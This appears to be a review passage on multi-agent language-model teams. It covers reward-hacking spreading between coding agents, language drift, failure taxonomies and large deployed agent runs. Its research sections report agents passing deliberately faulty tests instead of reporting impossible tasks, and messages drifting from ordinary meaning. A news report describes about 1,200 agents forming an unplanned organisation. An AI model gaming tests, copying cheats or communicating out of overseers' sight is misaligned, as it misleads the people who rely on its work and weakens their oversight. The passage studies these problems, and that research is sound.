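The evidence covers one model and one game. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as approving code only after its tests have passed. Even when complete logs could be sent, the trained agents accepted work without a complete log in 33.0% of their verdicts, although in many of these cases the log they received was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

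### Copying a teammate's cheating

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, coding agents worked on problems where one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. Agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to write code just to satisfy the tests. But the team's shared record marked code as accepted whenever it passed the tests, which gave agents a reason to cheat.

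GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of copying, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat even if they don't see an example.

Vaid therefore also planted records and assigned them to agents at random. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheats and 96% when it contained one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Luna's high rate without a cheat in the record is probably due to a sentence in the instructions saying that passing code counts as accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they saw this sentence and no teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 without the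 sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

The models' weights never changed, so the effect came from context, and it faded when the context was lost. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

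Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but the experiments did not try this.

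Unwanted behaviour can also come from training and context together. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B documents about a flawed testing system, then rewarded it for passing that system's tests. It learned to pass without solving the problems. Other models without this training then saw ten of its passing programs before working on different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

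Almost no cheating spread from versions of the Qwen model that had only read the documents or only had the reward training, so the habit came from training and spread through shared code. Code review by either the coder or a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Drifting away from ordinary language

If agents earn rewards only for completing a task together, nothing requires their messages to keep their usual meaning. The clearest measurements come from small networks. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. They then trained together, with the quality of the German as the only reward. On a scale where higher scores mean closer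 agreement with human translations, the results were:

| Training | German | English in between |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Second agent only | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both agents | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both agents, with rewards for fluent English that matches a picture | 27.9 | 26.2 |

Joint training improved the German, but the score for the English fell by more than half. This drift was not necessary for better performance in this experiment. About three quarters of the improvement was possible without changing the English at all, and rewarding good English improved the German further.

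Other early work found more ways to limit drift. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) alternated self-play with training on human negotiations. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied the agent, trained the copy on the task and trained the original to imitate it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, froze the part of the model that wrote sentences and trained only the choice among 20 candidate sentences. Their agents communicated with people better than agents trained by the other methods in the paper.

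The strongest theoretical result for current models concerns a single model's reasoning rather than messages between agents. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding a model only for correct answers allows unlimited language drift, because any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Supervised training limits drift by also giving the model reasoning to imitate.

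They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning, so it can count a model as drifting when the model only becomes more certain of the right answer. The proof does not establish how much a practical limit would lower that reward.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that joint training could push messages the same way, because agents gain by sending only the distinctions their partners need. There is little direct evidence from large language models. Interacting in context, without training, does not seem to be enough. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared people with models given no extra training, as each repeatedly described images to a partner. People shortened their descriptions and developed terms specific to that partner, but the models did neither.

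Joint training does not always produce a private code. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar (2025) rewarded agents for messages that influenced other agents in a game based on *Among Us*, and the agents held useful discussions in natural language. The cooperative negotiators that Liao and colleagues trained also worked well with people.

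Different agents can interpret the same ordinary-looking message differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on the same events and lets them rely only on terms they apply in nearly the same way. This rule reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%.

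## What records of large agent teams in use show

Companies now run agent teams far larger than those in the experiments, and some of them publish how many agents they used, what the work cost and what went wrong. Such records can show that a team is able to do a task, or that agents sometimes organise without instructions. For example, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents meant to work separately formed an unplanned organisation, in which a lead agent often assigned work to others. These records are much weaker evidence about causes, because hardly anyone repeats a large job without the team, or with independent agents on the same budget.

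### Anthropic's research system

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025), the best-known account from a developer, describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent reads the user's request, plans the work and saves the plan outside its context to avoid losing it. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to create more, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. Anthropic improved this system mainly by rewriting prompts, whereas Moonshot trained the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, which has a similar structure.

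On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic gives only this relative gain, not the underlying scores. If the maximum score is 100%, Opus 4 alone scored at most 52.6%. Anthropic also chose the tasks, and says the team does especially well on questions that split into several independent searches. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Subagents could take different companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

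The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a different test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

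Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem, and that separate contexts let them use more than one agent could. If so, a single agent with four times the usual token allowance, or several independent attempts, might achieve much of the same gain. The 80% figure is a correlation from one benchmark, so it does not show that tokens produced 80% of the team's advantage on the internal test.

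Anthropic's developers designed much of the way the agents were organised. Early versions of the system created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The developers studied how skilled people do research and wrote those methods into the prompts. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The prompts also include suggested team sizes: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

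Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding work was a poor fit for teams of agents because it has fewer parts that they can do in parallel. A larger test followed in February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

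According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the compiler's code was below the standard of an expert programmer, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those from the established compiler GCC with its optimisations switched off. The slides also describe a stage at which extra agents were useless, because building the kernel was a single test and one problem could block all 16 agents. Carlini changed the test so that GCC compiled most of the kernel and the new compiler only the remaining files, which let the agents work on different bugs. The agents had plenty of freedom to choose their next tasks, but they could not divide this work until Carlini made that change.

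Anthropic's research subagents of 2025 could not coordinate with one another, but the company has since built more communication into its tools. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes Claude Code's experimental agent teams, which have a shared task list, direct messages between teammates and file locks that prevent conflicting edits.

### Why teams fail

Developers have reasons to publish their successes, so collections of failed runs are a useful correction. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are complete records of a team's messages and actions, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts first read about 150 traces and derived failure categories from them. Three of the experts then labelled the same traces independently and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where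 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished categories to the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

The result was 14 types of failure in three classes:

| Class | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task's requirements |
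| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong checks, missing or incomplete checks, stopping too early |

In one case from the second class, an agent that handled a phone app had information about the required username format but did not pass it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it, and the login failed repeatedly. In a case from the third class, a team wrote a chess program, and the team's reviewer approved it without testing whether it followed the game's rules.

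Many of these failures can happen without a team, since a single agent can repeat a step, ignore an instruction or stop too soon. The two types that most clearly depend on having a teammate, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for less than 3% of the total. But a missing check may look like one agent's mistake when it happened because the designers didn't assign the check to any agent.

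Cemri and colleagues argue that better organisation could prevent many of the failures, and tried two kinds of repair. One made the prompts clearer about roles and checking, and the other changed the structure of the team. They tested them on ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers, and on AG2, in which agents solve mathematics problems through conversation. The success rates, in percent, were:

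| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small complete programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (single functions) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

ChatDev's new structure let the team return to earlier stages instead of going through each only once. The largest gain, 15.6 points, is probably five more working programs out of 32, and the improved team still failed most of the time. For AG2, rewriting the prompts helped at least as much as reorganising the agents. The repairs show that the scaffold caused some of the failures, which a count of failures alone could not establish, but they do not show that a repaired team beats one agent on the same budget.

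Counting failures has another weakness, because successful teams make many of the same mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models investigating faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so some repetition may just be part of exploring a problem. The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, gave several model judges the same final responses and correct answers, and the judges sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed.

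Which failures occur also depends on how much the agents share. Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context, and finds that three of the earlier failure types, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, do not arise there in their original form. Other failures occur instead, such as a leader that stays silent, a teammate's ability that no other agent discovers, or delegated work that never reaches the result.

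### The failures in AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents with private contexts under controlled conditions, so the agents' failures make a useful comparison. It places teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game with 100 tasks. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. No agent has all the skills, and agents learn about each other's work only through chat. Each agent takes one action per round, with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds.

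The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of the tasks, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini with 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B with 20.0%. All four were small or older models by September 2026, so these scores don't measure what the strongest models can do. Coordination and construction tasks were the hardest, and sending more messages did not guarantee success. GPT-5 Mini sent about 44 per task, four times as many as Gemini.

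Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's runs into six types. The largest type, at 37.7%, was stale or redundant messages. In one run, an agent asked whether the sticks were ready after its teammate had already finished the staff that needed them. Cemri and colleagues also found repetition, but here agents repeat themselves because they cannot see what the others have done. In another 16.4% of the messages, agents confused their roles, for example by asking the wrong teammate for coal. In 11.5%, they declared the task finished too early, which Cemri and colleagues also found. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Shu and colleagues counted only messages while Cemri and colleagues labelled whole runs.

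The paper reports that less than a third of actions contributed to success. Shu and colleagues had a model trace backward from the final result to find the actions that helped produce it, and they counted every failed task as zero. In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions were useful. Multiplying this by the success rate of 52% gives the published figure of 32%, which therefore reflects how often teams failed as much as how much effort they wasted.

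Unlike most operating records, AgentWorld has controls. Using Gemini, Shu and colleagues got these success rates:

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a human-written plan but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator that sees every message | 60.0% |

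Success more than doubled when agents could send messages, so communication clearly helped these teams. The other differences are less certain. Most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 34 or 35, which suggests that the controls used a smaller set of tasks on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%. If so, the coordinator's advantage would be two tasks. The single agent was also at a disadvantage because it took fewer actions. It averaged 28 rounds, or about 28 actions, while even a team of three, averaging 26.4 rounds, would take about 79.

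### Ten thousand agents and a Millennium Prize problem

The most impressive record so far is from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force develops speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The proof also has a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

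OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them communicate only within their group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so agents evidently did a lot of work between messages. OpenAI does not say how the group divided its work or whether some agents led others.

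People made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that smooth flow always lasts and others for a proof that it can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
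- They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The successful group received such guidance.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available during the work.

A rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems influenced the decision to try the problem. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although the final proof used a similar method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

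The proof is correct, but the run doesn't show how much communication between the agents helped, because other things changed too. The model was new and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the amount of computation was enormous, and people carried ideas between groups. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did about as much work as one agent would do in a century. The same number of agents could have done that much work in the same time without communicating.

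Communication may have helped. The solution for fluids without viscosity gave later agents a better starting point, much as shared improvements did when Park and colleagues had teams pack shapes and compress programs. But people gave the later agents that solution, and could have given it to agents that never exchanged messages. A fair test would be to run such agents with the same model and the same number of tokens, 130 billion, and use Lean to check whether any of them had found a proof.
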